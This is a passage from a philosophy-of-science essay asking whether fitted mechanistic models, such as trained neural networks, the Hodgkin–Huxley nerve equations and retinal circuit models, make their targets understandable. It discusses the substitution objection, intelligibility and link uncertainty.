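# Does a mechanistic model make a system more understandable, and who explains the model?

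## Mechanistic models, their targets and what it means to understand either

A mechanistic model describes how a system works by naming its parts, what each part does and how together they produce the system's behaviour. The system being modelled is called the target system, or target. Physiologists build such models of nerve cells, climate scientists build them of the atmosphere, and computer scientists now build them of trained neural networks, the programs behind today's artificial intelligence. The model may be a diagram, a set of equations or another program. Often it is a program that a computer has adjusted to fit data from the target. Critics of this practice object that researchers have only replaced one opaque system with another, which can be called the substitution objection. Whether it holds depends on what we require of a model and what we mean by understanding.

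The philosophers Crook and Kästner point out in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman* that statisticians call any trained network a model, whatever its purpose, while philosophers of science use the word only for a structure that somebody builds to represent a target. Below, "model" has only the philosophers' sense, and "target network" means a neural network that somebody is trying to explain.

### What a trained neural network is

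An artificial neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of simple steps. Its basic element is the unit, which is loosely modelled on a nerve cell. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a *weight*, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the sum, such as replacing any negative number with zero. The result is the unit's *activation*. With inputs of 3 and 1 and weights of 0.5 and −2, the sum is −0.5, so under this rule the activation is 0. If the first input rises to 6, the activation becomes 1. Units are arranged in *layers*, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next, from the raw data (such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph) to the final answer.

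A training program sets the network's weights, which start out more or less random. It runs the network on an example, measures how far the answer is from the desired one, works out how much each weight contributed to the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this many times. People choose the number of layers, the kinds of unit, the connections between them and the learning rule. According to Crook and Kästner, training then determines which groups of units work together, how they are organised and how they solve the task.

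The owner of such a network can read every weight and record every activation. *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2018) quotes the neuroscientists Gao and Ganguli, who observed that researchers know the complete wiring of their artificial networks, the behaviour of every unit, the learning rule and the whole training history. Gao and Ganguli still thought that researchers lacked a meaningful understanding of the networks, and they were not sure what would count as having one.

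With enough arithmetic, a reader can use the numbers to calculate the network's output for any input. But the numbers don't show which aspect of a photograph led to the answer "cat", or whether the same thing would happen with a fox. Crook and Kästner trace the difficulty to two causes. First, training produces a working network without an explanation of it, so somebody has to work the explanation out afterwards. Second, even once somebody has the explanation, it may be too intricate for a human being to hold in mind. Progress on the first problem does not guarantee progress on the second.

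### Parts and activities, or behaviour alone

Some models only reproduce what a target does. A curve fitted to past sea levels may predict tomorrow's high tide quite well without any mention of the moon. A mechanistic model has to show what produces the behaviour. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), the usual starting point for saying what that involves, defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* lists this definition among the three characterisations that philosophers cite most.

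Entities are the parts, activities are what the parts do, and organisation covers where the parts are and the order, speed and duration of their activities. One of Machamer and colleagues' examples is the sodium channel, a protein in the membrane of nerve cells. At rest, the inside of the cell is electrically negative. When the voltage across the membrane starts to shift, it repels positive charges on a corkscrew-shaped stretch of the protein. The corkscrew turns and a pore opens. Hairpin-shaped pieces of the protein then move into the pore, where their pattern of charges lets sodium through and keeps other ions out. Sodium ions enter the cell, making the inside more positive.

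Each step in a mechanism brings about the next. If one writes a mechanism as A → B → C, the explanation is in the arrows, and an arrow that nobody can spell out as an activity leaves a gap. How far down the explanation must go is a matter of convention. Machamer and colleagues say that a description "bottoms out" in whatever a field accepts as unproblematic, which for molecular biologists means molecules and ions and hardly ever quantum physics. Trained networks are unusual because everyone understands their bottom level, which is multiplication and addition. The arrows that researchers lack are higher up, between groups of units and what those groups do.

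### The nerve impulse, a disputed case

A nerve impulse is a brief reversal of the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane that travels along the fibre. The standard equations for it come from Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, who worked with the giant nerve fibre of the squid. Their method was the voltage clamp. As Holland, de Regt and Drukarch (2024), in *Two scientific perspectives on nerve signal propagation*, describe it, a feedback circuit holds the membrane at a chosen voltage while the experimenter measures the current that this takes. Hodgkin and Huxley treated the membrane as an electrical circuit and wrote the total current as

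$$I = C_M \frac{dV}{dt} + g_K (V - V_K) + g_{Na} (V - V_{Na}) + g_L (V - V_L)$$

Here V is the voltage relative to its resting value and C_M is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The other terms are currents of potassium, sodium and a small leak of other ions. Each g is a conductance, which measures how easily that kind of ion crosses the membrane, and V_K, V_Na and V_L are the voltages at which the potassium, sodium and leak currents stop.

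The sodium and potassium conductances change with voltage and time, and in 1952 nobody knew how the ions got across. Hodgkin and Huxley saw little hope of calculating the changes from first principles and looked for formulas that would match the measurements. For potassium they chose

$$g_K = \bar{g}_K\, n^4, \qquad \frac{dn}{dt} = \alpha_n (1 - n) - \beta_n n$$

where $\bar{g}_K$ is a constant, n runs from 0 to 1, and α_n and β_n are rates that depend on the voltage. The fourth power had a practical motive. The measured conductance rises after a delay but falls without one, and the fourth power of n does the same. A fifth or sixth power might have fitted better, but they did not think it worth the complication.

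Hodgkin and Huxley derived the rates from data. From one series of twelve recordings of a single fibre, each at a different voltage, they estimated the level at which n settled and how quickly it got there. At a shift of 109 millivolts, n settled at 0.961 with a time constant of 1.05 milliseconds, which makes α_n 0.915 and β_n 0.037 per millisecond. They plotted all such values against voltage and fitted smooth formulas to the points, such as β_n = 0.125 exp(V/80), with V in millivolts.

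All of this described membranes at fixed voltages. The real test was to let the voltage vary and solve the equations. Holland and colleagues report that the solutions captured the impulse's shape, size, threshold and speed, so the equations reproduced much more than the curves used to build them.

Hodgkin and Huxley described potassium as crossing the membrane only where four similar particles occupy a certain region, with n as the proportion of particles in the right position, but warned that this was "unlikely to provide a correct picture of the membrane". They committed themselves further on other points. Sodium conductance grows by a factor of about 2.7 for every 4 millivolts. At room temperature, a particle with a single electronic charge would need about 25 millivolts for the same effect, so whatever moves in the membrane must behave as though it carried roughly six charges. They also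 rejected their own earlier idea that a negatively charged carrier brings sodium inwards, because such carriers would first have produced a large outward current, which did not appear in the recordings.

Carrillo and Knuuttila (2023), in *Mechanisms and the problem of abstract models*, review the philosophical debate that followed. Carl Craver, one of the three philosophers behind the 2000 definition, holds that the equations only sketch how the impulse might come about, since they leave out how ions cross the membrane. On his view, the explanation came decades later, after experimenters had detected currents through discrete channels in the 1970s and Roderick MacKinnon's group had crystallised the potassium channel in the late 1990s. Marcel Weber replies that the equations explain as much of physics does, by combining experimental regularities with general laws. Arnon Levy thinks they explain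 because they are abstract: they add up the behaviour of many small gates into a total current, and we can see what the total does without knowing how one gate works. The history *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* treats the description as purely mathematical, with no commitment to underlying structures. That is hard to reconcile with the argument about the six charges, although the 1952 paper does not include ion channels.

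Craver wants a mechanistic model to account for all aspects of the phenomenon. Carrillo and Knuuttila note that mathematical models typically simplify and idealise, so hardly any would qualify. It seems more useful to ask at what level of detail a model is mechanistic, because the same model can be mechanistic at one level and only match behaviour at the next. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations divide the current into sodium and potassium parts, which really exist and which experimenters can alter separately. One level down, the term n⁴ is a curve chosen to fit the data, with a speculative physical interpretation.

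### What "fitted" means

A person can write a model down in full, as James Watson did with his diagram of molecular biology, in which DNA gives rise to RNA and RNA to protein. Whoever draws that diagram can give a reason for every arrow. In a *fitted* model, an automatic procedure sets the details by adjusting them to data from the target. Hodgkin and Huxley's model lies somewhere in between. They took the constants from recordings, but they chose the form of the equations themselves and could say what the fourth power in them was for.

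A trained network that serves as a model of something else, such as a brain region, is a much purer case. People choose the architecture, but training determines the rest, including how the units divide the work, so there is no designer to ask why a given unit is there. When the target is itself a network, researchers often train the model too. They commonly use sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which are networks that learn to reconstruct or imitate part of a larger one in a more readable form.

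Fitting a model improves whatever the error measure captures. If that measure compares only outputs, any internal structure that produces the right outputs will score equally well, even one quite unlike the target's.

### Matching outputs, matching steps and being usable

Three questions about a model are easy to run together:

- Does it give the same outputs as the target, including in cases that played no part in the fitting?
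- Does it reach them by the same inner steps? (The usual word for this is faithfulness.)
- Can a person reason with it? (This is intelligibility.)

Two programs can add numbers below one hundred in different ways. One looks up each sum in a table of 10,000 stored answers, and the other adds digit by digit and carries. Their outputs are identical, so comparing outputs can't distinguish them, but either program would be a false account of how the other works. An exact copy of a target network matches the original in every output and every step, but is no easier to follow. Gao and Ganguli, quoted by Chirimuuta, make a similar point about brains. If they could predict behaviour only by running a simulation detailed down to the ion channels, they would be reluctant to say that they understood how the behaviour arises. A simple diagram with five boxes may be easy to reason with but wrong about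 both outputs and steps.

Experimenters can settle the question about outputs by measurement, and the question about inner steps too if they have enough access to the target. Intelligibility is harder to define because it involves a person. The most widely used definition comes from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. In a passage Chirimuuta quotes, they imagine an oracle that predicts every observation correctly but gives no hint of how. They deny that it would be a scientific theory, since scientists also want to grasp how predictions come about and to develop a feeling for what follows in a concrete situation. *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, a review of de Regt's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives the full criterion, which is that a theory is intelligible for scientists in a given context if they can "recognize the qualitatively characteristic consequences"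 of it "without performing exact calculations".

A model can be intelligible in some of its consequences and not in others. The sodium term in the nerve equation, g_Na(V − V_Na), is an example. A physiologist can see from it, without calculating, that the current must vanish when V equals V_Na and reverse direction beyond it, and that changing the sodium concentration outside the cell will move the point of reversal. But to find the speed of a travelling impulse, she has to solve the equations.

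A reader without the training sees the same term as a row of symbols. De Regt and Dieks include this dependence on the reader in their criterion with the words "for scientists" and "in context", and in the book, scientists' skills are the main factor determining which qualities of a theory help. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, de Regt surveys nearly three centuries of physics and finds that visualisation and mechanical pictures helped in some periods and not in others. Calling a model intelligible therefore requires saying to whom, and an opaque model may become intelligible as people gain practice with it.

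The criterion is only a sufficient condition, so a theory might be intelligible without involving qualitative reasoning. It also does not ensure that an intelligible theory is true. De Regt therefore adds that understanding a phenomenon requires an explanation that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and does not contradict itself. The reviewer doubts that this is enough, because a just-so story, invented afterwards to fit the known observations, appears to meet all these conditions.

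### Signs that somebody understands

De Regt and Dieks's criterion concerns the theory or model. For understanding the phenomenon itself, Crook and Kästner list several abilities, each a matter of degree. Someone who understands a phenomenon can make rough predictions about it without exact calculation, which extends de Regt and Dieks's idea from the theory to the phenomenon. She can also give detailed and productive answers to a broad range of questions about it. And she can intervene on it and control it, or at least describe the intervention if nobody could carry it out in practice.

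Hodgkin and Huxley's equations for the nerve impulse support many rough predictions about voltage and current. However, Holland and colleagues report that the model cannot explain why a nerve gives off heat as the impulse passes and then reabsorbs some of it. Some kinds of intervention also required more knowledge of the nerve's parts. Biologists could alter the sodium channel's structure and record how its opening and closing changed only after they had worked out its amino acid sequence.

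Crook and Kästner deliberately leave open how the abilities are related, so their list can't be used to rank someone who predicts well but controls badly against someone who does the reverse. The rough predictions, answers and interventions can also concern either the nerve or the equations. A student who has mastered the equations has all three abilities with respect to them, and can say at once what happens when n rises or V_Na falls. How far those abilities extend to the nerve depends on how well the equations match it.

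## The argument that a fitted model only replaces one opaque system with another

One can write the substitution objection as three premises and a conclusion:

1. The target is too complex for a person to grasp.
2. A model that matches the target closely must be about as complex as the target.
3. A person can understand a target through a model only if she understands the model.
4. Therefore a closely matching model does not help anybody understand the target.

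The argument also leads to a regress. Suppose somebody tries to understand the fitted model by making a model of it. The fitted model is now the target, so the premises apply again, and if the new model matches it closely, nobody can understand the new model either. The same is true of any further model.

A model that is "about as complex" as its target could still be slightly simpler, which might help if the target is only just too complex for a person to understand. The critics' argument therefore needs targets that are far too complex to understand. Brains plausibly are, and so are the networks behind chatbots, which have billions of weights.

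### Bonini's paradox and Chirimuuta's trade-off

This worry predates today's networks. In *Computer simulation of human behavior*, Dutton and Starbuck (1971) gave the usual statement of what is now called Bonini's paradox, after the Stanford business professor Charles Bonini. As a model of a complex system becomes more complete, it becomes harder to understand, and a fully realistic model is as hard to understand as the system itself. Dutton and Starbuck knew the field well and analysed 2,034 simulation studies for *Computer Simulation Models of Human Behavior*, an article published the same year. People had written those simulations by hand, so the paradox concerns only how much a person can take in. A trained network adds another difficulty, because nobody chose its details.

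Chirimuuta develops the argument for the motor cortex, a region of the brain that controls movement. Engineers implant electrodes there so that paralysed people can move a cursor or a robotic arm, and they need a program, a decoder, that turns the recorded firing of neurons into a movement. The decoder of Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986) assumes that each neuron fires most when the intended movement is in its preferred direction, and less the further the movement departs from it. It then adds up the preferred directions, weighting each by the neuron's firing rate:

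$$\vec{M} = \sum_i r_i\, \vec{d}_i$$

Here r_i is the firing rate of neuron i, d_i is an arrow of length 1 in its preferred direction, and M is the predicted movement. If one neuron prefers "down" and fires 40 times a second, and another prefers "left" and fires 10 times a second, the sum points down and about 14 degrees to the left. A reader can see that more firing from the second neuron would turn the predicted movement further left.

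The decoder wrongly assumes that firing follows a cosine curve and that the neurons' preferred directions are evenly spread. Researchers nevertheless used linear models like it to decode motor cortex for nearly three decades. A later linear decoder, the Kalman filter, also continually predicted where the movement was heading, which smoothed out noise. Then Sussillo and colleagues trained a recurrent network, one with feedback loops, to associate recordings with intended movements, without assuming anything about what the neurons encode. It moved the cursor to its targets faster than a Kalman filter did and was less affected by day-to-day changes in the neurons. But its builders could not say, without running it, how a faster intended movement would change the firing.

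Chirimuuta gives four reasons why the older models were intelligible: they came with a picture of how the neurons might be wired, their assumptions about the neural code were explicit, they were linear or nearly so, and their builders knew what function the models computed. The trained network has none of these features. She argues that it lost them in becoming more accurate, because the real relation between movement and firing is complicated and nonlinear, and the network predicts well by coming closer to that relation. She finds the same pattern in models of the retina and the visual cortex.

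Chirimuuta expects the trade-off between prediction and understanding to outlast any progress in reverse engineering networks. She argues that even if somebody managed to write down the equations hidden in the trained network, they would still be far less intelligible than the old ones, since they would be nonlinear and contain many more terms. A neuroscientist could not look them over and sense how changing one variable would affect the rest.

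Chirimuuta expects this trade-off only where simple functions approximate the target badly and researchers want predictions outside the laboratory, where they can't simplify the conditions. The networks she discusses are also not mechanistic models, because their units do not represent neurons and researchers used them only to find a function that links movement to firing. Crook and Kästner think the argument also applies to networks that are supposed to match anatomy, because those are just as large and hard to interpret. They seem right about the difficulty, but researchers who managed to interpret a network whose parts match parts of the brain would learn something from it, which may not be true of the networks Chirimuuta discusses.

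The regress has occurred in practice. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* remarks that "we now need scientific models of our scientific models." It describes a project in which researchers trained a transformer, the type of network used in chatbots, on data from calcium imaging, which records the activity of many neurons at once. Nobody could interpret the transformer, so the researchers fitted a sparse autoencoder to it.

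In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) make a similar argument about research whose ultimate target is an AI system rather than a living one. They criticize mechanistic interpretability, the search for the mechanisms inside trained networks. They hold that complex systems rarely reduce to a few simple mechanisms, and that a network that fills terabytes may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They recommend working from the top down, starting with patterns spread across many units, and still expect to learn something about networks at this coarser level.

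### Does a close match require equal complexity?

Premise 2 is true of exact copies. Whether it is true of other models depends on how closely the model has to match the system and in what respect. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, endorse a maxim from the field that nobody interprets a neural network as such, only a network at some scale of precision. They add that somebody must also choose how to measure precision. An engineer who wants to guarantee that a system is safe needs a finer account than one who wants to nudge its behaviour. At the finest scale, an account would reproduce a lot of noise, which nobody needs to understand.

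A fitted model can also be more complicated than its target requires. In an experiment that The Transmitter reports, Keyon Vafa and colleagues used Newton's laws to generate tens of millions of artificial planetary orbits, then trained a transformer on them. It predicted future positions very accurately. But when the researchers trained it further to give the gravitational forces behind the orbits, its answers made no sense, implying different laws of gravity for different subsets of the data. The transformer had apparently put together many rules of thumb that worked for the solar systems in its training data, although one short law accounts for all the orbits. The researchers knew that law in advance, whereas nobody knows whether the motor cortex follows anything so compact.

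Trained networks sometimes contain compact structure too. Crook and Kästner cite work by Cammarata and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. The part that detects curves has more than 50,000 weights, yet the researchers found that it carries out an algorithm that can be described in a few sentences. To check this, they rebuilt that part from their description and compared its behaviour with the original's. This refutes the general claim that a description must be about as complex as the thing described. But it covers only one task in one network, and people already had a concept of curves.

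There is some reason to expect compact structure more widely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a network which does well on new examples must have learned regularities in its training data, and regularities allow a shorter description. A network trained on random data can only memorise. However, a network could learn a million unrelated regularities, each short to describe, and the full list would be too long for anyone to understand. Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording, in *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* (2019), doubt that trained networks compress well enough for people to grasp them. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between two behaviours of the same network.

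One part of Bonini's paradox holds generally. If a person keeps adding true details to a good, simple model of a system, the model usually gets harder to reason with. Crook and Kästner grant Chirimuuta this much about individual models.

### Whether people could understand what a network has learned

A short description doesn't help someone who lacks the concepts in it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the concepts a network uses and the concepts people have as two overlapping sets. With effort and a good explanation, people could learn some of the network's concepts that they don't yet have. Others, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, might be impossible to translate into anything a person could understand. If a network's behaviour depends heavily on alien concepts, researchers could find every mechanism in it and still be unable to say what any of them is for.

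They therefore think that interpretability research depends on a conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything that matters for the behaviour of such an intelligence, and in its weak form, most of it. Both forms apply only to intelligences within some "explanatory complexity class", a notion that Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw by analogy with computer science and leave for others to define. They offer no argument for either form, but they say that if even the weak form is false, mechanistic interpretability will run into obstacles that it cannot overcome, and researchers who took it up for the sake of AI safety should consider doing something else.

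The conjecture directly denies premise 1 if both sides mean the same thing by "grasp", but they may not. The strong form allows people unlimited time, concise explanations, memory aids and other tools, whereas de Regt and Dieks's criterion of intelligibility allows no exact calculation. A mathematician with a notebook may check and accept every line of a very long proof without knowing why the theorem is true or what would happen if one assumption changed. So explanatory optimism could be true, in that people can follow any network's workings, even if some of those workings are unintelligible by de Regt and Dieks's criterion.

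Premise 1 is easiest to defend as a claim about what people can do now with the raw numbers. Nobody can look at billions of weights and predict what the network will do. Better concepts and a better description might make this possible, and no one has shown that they couldn't, either for networks or for brains.

### Partial understanding of a rich model

Crook and Kästner argue that an accurate model may help more than a simple one even if it is too complicated for anyone to understand fully. In their example, the target has five interacting factors that together produce a single number, y. Bob's model adds two terms, and he understands it perfectly. Alice's model has five terms, one for each factor. She multiplies the first four by 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, but she sometimes mixes up the multipliers and always leaves out the fifth term.

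Crook and Kästner give no values for the factors and no multiplier for the fifth, so the numbers below are only illustrative. Suppose that the target follows

$$y = 0.8f_1 + 0.9f_2 + 0.7f_3 + 0.2f_4 + 0.3f_5$$

and that the terms in both models measure the factors exactly. Bob calculates f₁ + f₂. Alice drops the last term and swaps 0.9 with 0.7.

| Values of the five factors | True y | Bob | Alice |
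|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 10, 8, 5, 4 | 20.8 | 15 | 19.2 |
| 5, 10, 18, 5, 4 | 27.8 | 15 | 28.2 |
| 5, 10, 0, 0, 0 | 13 | 15 | 11 |

With the first set of values, Alice is off by 1.6 and Bob by 5.8. When the third factor rises by 10, Alice sees that y must rise, but nothing in Bob's model changes. He does as well as she does only when the factors missing from his model are zero. The early motor cortex decoders were in roughly the same position, since they did well while experimenters restricted the movements.

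The example disproves premise 3 if "understands the model" means "understands all of it". Crook and Kästner say that whether scientists actually gain more from complex models is an empirical question. Alice does gain more, because of three features of the example.

The first is that Alice's terms correspond to the target's factors. Alice could replace her first and third terms with their sum, p = f₁ + f₃, and their difference, q = f₁ − f₃. Since 0.75p + 0.05q equals 0.8f₁ + 0.7f₃, the new model gives the same outputs as the old one for any values. With the first row's numbers, p is 13. If Alice takes p for a real part of the target, she will expect y to fall by 9.75 when an experimenter disables that part, but no such part exists. Disabling the first factor lowers y by 4, and disabling the third lowers it by 5.6. She still predicts y as well as before, but she is wrong about how to control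 it. A model fitted only to outputs can easily have this problem.

Her model also adds its terms, so leaving one out changes the prediction only by that term's value. Suppose instead that the fifth factor is a switch, and y drops to zero whenever it is off. Alice, who ignores the fifth factor, will still predict 19.2 when it is off, and Bob's 15 will be closer to the truth. Crook and Kästner say her missing term stands for the parts of a network that nobody has deciphered. In a strongly nonlinear network, the kind that worries Chirimuuta, an undeciphered part may well act as a switch.

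Finally, the example measures understanding by prediction, which is only one of the three abilities that Crook and Kästner ask for. Chirimuuta could reply that Bob has something Alice lacks, a complete picture that he can think about and use to suggest new experiments. She thinks false models can provide understanding if they are true enough for a purpose. Crook and Kästner follow the philosopher Catherine Elgin in requiring a body of information grounded in fact. So Chirimuuta disagrees with them partly about trained networks and partly about whether fluency with a wrong model counts as understanding the brain.

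### Link uncertainty

Sullivan (2022) gives a different reply in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*. She argues that the main obstacle to understanding through a model is *link uncertainty*, her term for a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to its target, rather than opacity.

She begins with a model that nobody finds opaque, Thomas Schelling's simulation of segregated neighbourhoods. Two kinds of coin on a checkerboard represent people of two races, and empty squares represent vacant houses. A person moves to the nearest vacant house if more than 70 per cent of their neighbours are of the other race. Someone with eight neighbours moves if six of them are of the other race but stays if only five are. Everybody is willing to live in a local minority, yet after enough moves the board becomes segregated.

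A reader can master this model in a few minutes and learn how segregation could arise, but still not know why any real city is segregated. Sullivan notes that evidence on whether such preferences drive real moves was limited and came only years later, in studies by Clark (1991, 1992). If institutional racism had caused all actual segregation, the model would explain none of it, however well people understood its rules.

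She also argues that it isn't necessary. Schelling's simulation can run in any programming language or by hand with coins, and someone who uses it to think about cities doesn't need to know which, or to follow the moves of a particular coin. Similarly, a climate scientist whose program computes factorials doesn't need to know which of two standard procedures it uses, because both give the same results.

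These examples show that people can do without knowledge of low-level detail, but not that they can do without knowledge of the model altogether. In Schelling's case, everyone knows the rule that explains the result. Reducing link uncertainty requires some understanding of the model first. Clark could test whether preferences drive real moves only because they are the known cause of moves in the model. Sullivan also discusses Deep Patient, a network that predicts illnesses such as schizophrenia and severe diabetes from medical records more accurately than its competitors. If nobody knows which patterns in the records its predictions depend on, researchers can't check whether those patterns have anything to do with the causes of the illness.

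In later work Sullivan describes opacity as largely an external problem of connecting the model to the target, and says that the higher-level features the model relies on matter, while its inner details do not. This is compatible with a weaker version of premise 3, which seems true in general: to understand a target through a model, a person must understand the model at the level where she compares it with the target. That level varies between models. In Schelling's model it is a single rule about neighbours, and in a mechanistic model of a network it is usually the parts and their connections, because the model is meant to get those right.

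In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan argues that the trained networks used in science work like highly idealised toy models, which can be useful without resembling their targets. This may well be true of a network that forecasts illnesses, but it does not help a mechanistic model, which is meant to describe the target's parts and fails if the target has no parts like the ones it describes.

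### What experiments on a model can add

Even when a model is opaque, researchers can experiment on it more freely than on a brain. They can copy it, remove any part, restore the part and run the same test again. Crook and Kästner add that such work avoids the ethical limits on animal experiments and does not depend on finding a suitable species. Researchers can also train the model again with one thing changed, which nobody can do with an animal's life history.

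One of their examples concerns working memory, the ability to hold something in mind for a short time. Kozachkov and colleagues investigated whether brief changes in the strength of connections between neurons contribute to it by training recurrent networks to remember items over a delay, some with such changes built in and some without. Both kinds withstood distractions. But the networks with changing connections performed the task better as connections were removed, and their activity looked more like activity in the prefrontal cortex of primates. Learning this didn't require deciphering the individual weights. The substitution objection's conclusion is therefore too strong, because a model can contribute to understanding before anybody fully understands it. Here the networks supported a hypothesis, which neuroscientists still have to test on brains.

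Much of this advantage disappears when the target is itself a trained network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that researchers can already observe such a network exactly, repeat experiments on it perfectly, and change any value at any point. A second network fitted to the first is no easier to copy or cut, so it is worth having only if it is easier to understand. To this extent, the objection is stronger against interpretability research than against neuroscience. However, researchers can test a model of a network far more thoroughly than a model of a brain, because they can make the same change in both the model and its target and compare the results.

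But access alone does not produce understanding. *Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter, describes how neuroscientists have begun to study artificial networks with methods they use on brains, such as recording what single units respond to and cutting out circuits. It argues that this may not by itself bring anyone closer to understanding neural systems. Cutting out a unit shows that the behaviour depends on it, but somebody still has to explain what the unit contributes.

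### Where the regress stops

A chain of models can stop at the first one that somebody can reason with at the level her question requires. The regress argument rests on the assumption that every model in the chain is as complex as the one before, which is premise 2 again. But if each model leaves out details that do not matter for the question, the chain gets simpler. For this reason, climate scientists such as Isaac Held recommend building a series of models, from detailed to simple.

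A researcher can get an intelligible model just by drawing five boxes on a sheet of paper, so she also needs evidence for every link between the model and the original target. The calcium imaging project has two links, from the sparse autoencoder to the transformer and from the transformer to the neurons. Each added model makes the last one easier to read but adds a link to test, and errors can add up across the links. Suppose, for illustration, that the autoencoder is right about the transformer nine times in ten, and the transformer is right about the neurons nine times in ten. Someone who relies on the autoencoder may then be wrong about the neurons as often as twice in ten.

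The chain can also become circular. *Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity* introduces the term *semantic opacity* for cases in which translating a model's output into scientific concepts requires theoretical assumptions about the subject the model is meant to explain. This is most likely in exploratory work, where researchers have little theory to guide them. It could easily happen with the motor cortex, because neuroscientists still disagree about what its neurons encode. Suppose an autoencoder fitted to recordings from the motor cortex contains a unit that is active during leftward reaches. A researcher who thinks the neurons encode direction will label the unit "left", while one who thinks they control muscles will name a muscle group. Both labels may fit the recordings equally well. To choose between them, the researchers need an experiment that separates direction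 from muscle use, for instance by having an animal make the same reach with its arm in a different posture.

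## What models fitted to brains, cells and behaviour have explained

Fitted models are easier to judge in the retina than in the motor cortex, because physiologists already know a good deal about what retinal cells do. In *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019) raised the substitution objection against their own work. They answered it by taking a network fitted to the retina and reducing it to circuits with two or three parts.

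### Reducing a model of the retina to small circuits

In the retina, light-sensitive cells pass signals to bipolar cells, which pass them to ganglion cells. The fibres of the ganglion cells run to the brain. Amacrine cells, which are mostly inhibitory, alter the signals along the way. Physiologists call a cell ON if it responds when the light gets brighter and OFF if it responds when the light dims.

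The network has three layers. Its input is a film of natural scenes, its output is the firing rate of a ganglion cell in a salamander, and it predicts that rate almost as well as the cell's own variability allows. It also reproduces responses to artificial stimuli that it never received in training. Tanaka and colleagues studied four of these:

- Omitted stimulus response: when a regular series of flashes stops, the cell fires a large burst at about the time it would have responded to the next flash.
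- Latency coding: a stronger stimulus produces an earlier response.
- Motion reversal: when a moving bar turns back, nearby cells fire a burst after a fixed delay.
- Motion anticipation: the activity that a moving bar produces is shifted forward, which makes up for delays in the retina.

The first layer has eight types of unit, each repeated at 36 × 36 positions, so there are 10,368 units. Tanaka and colleagues calculated how much each one contributes to a given response. They imagined fading the stimulus in from nothing to full strength and worked out, at each stage, how much the output would change if the unit's activity rose slightly. The average over the whole fade is the unit's effective weight, G. Multiplied by the unit's activity z, it gives the unit's contribution, and the contributions add up exactly to the firing rate r:

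$$r = \sum_i G_i(s)\, z_i$$

where s is the stimulus. As an illustration, suppose that one unit drives the cell, and the firing rate is the unit's activity minus 2, or zero if that is negative. A stimulus that raises the activity to 6 gives a rate of 4. During the first third of the fade, changes in activity make no difference, and after that they count in full. So G is 2/3, and the contribution is 6 × 2/3 = 4. With a weaker stimulus that raises the activity only to 3, G drops to 1/3 and the rate to 1.

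When the whole screen flashes, all units of one type receive the same input, so the 10,368 contributions can be grouped into eight sums. For a moving bar, they can be grouped into 288 sums. Tanaka and colleagues then kept only the types with large contributions and connected them directly to the output.

For latency coding, two cell types remained. When the light dims, a fast OFF type excites the ganglion cell and a slow ON type inhibits it a little later. This inhibition cuts off the end of the response. It gets stronger the more the light dims, so the peak comes earlier. A reader can see without calculation that the peak should stop shifting if a drug blocks the ON pathway. Earlier drug experiments had shown that latency coding needs both pathways.

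The circuits for motion reversal and motion anticipation also have two types each. All three circuits resemble models that researchers had already built from experiments. That is some evidence that the network works as the retina does, although physiologists learned little new about these three responses.

The omitted stimulus response was different, because no earlier model accounted for it properly. One earlier model shifted the start of the burst, but not its peak, when the interval between flashes changed. Another relied on oscillations in bipolar cells that later recordings did not find. The reduction left one OFF type, which produces the small responses during the flashes, and two ON types, which produce the burst. One ON type peaks early and adds up the effects of several flashes, so it contributes most when they come in quick succession. The other peaks later and responds only to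 the last flash. The burst therefore comes later when the flashes are further apart. Tanaka and colleagues proposed that three bipolar cell pathways in the retina work the same way.

Each of these circuits covers only one kind of artificial stimulus. Nobody has a three-part circuit for natural films, and Chirimuuta's trade-off between prediction and understanding may well persist for them. *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes* (Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues, 2023) found that natural scenes engage a broader range of the network's pathways than random flicker does.

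### What later experiments confirmed

Maheswaranathan and colleagues also compared the network's inner units with 43 bipolar and amacrine cells recorded in other retinas. They had fitted the network only to ganglion cells, so nothing in the fitting forced its inner units to resemble bipolar or amacrine cells. For each recorded cell, they found the most similar of the network's sixteen unit types. On average, this match was about as close as the best match between two recorded cells. Retraining the network from a different random start gave much the same units.

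This is direct evidence about inner steps, and it reduces what Sullivan calls link uncertainty. But the recorded cells were mostly OFF cells, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues do not claim that any given layer of the network corresponds to bipolar or amacrine cells.

In *Temporal pattern recognition in retinal ganglion cells is mediated by dynamical inhibitory synapses*, Ebert, Buffet and colleagues (2024) tested the omitted stimulus response in mice. Normally, each extra millisecond between flashes delayed the response by 1.13 milliseconds on average. They then applied strychnine, which blocks one group of amacrine cells. The same 12 cells still responded, but each extra millisecond now delayed the response by only 0.07 milliseconds on average, so its timing no longer followed the rhythm of the flashes. A mechanism made only of excitatory bipolar pathways does not predict this change.

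Ebert and colleagues explain the timing by an inhibitory synapse that weakens with use. Their equation has the same form as Hodgkin and Huxley's equation for potassium:

$$\frac{dn}{dt} = k_{rec}(1 - n) - \beta k_{rel}\, p(V)\, n$$

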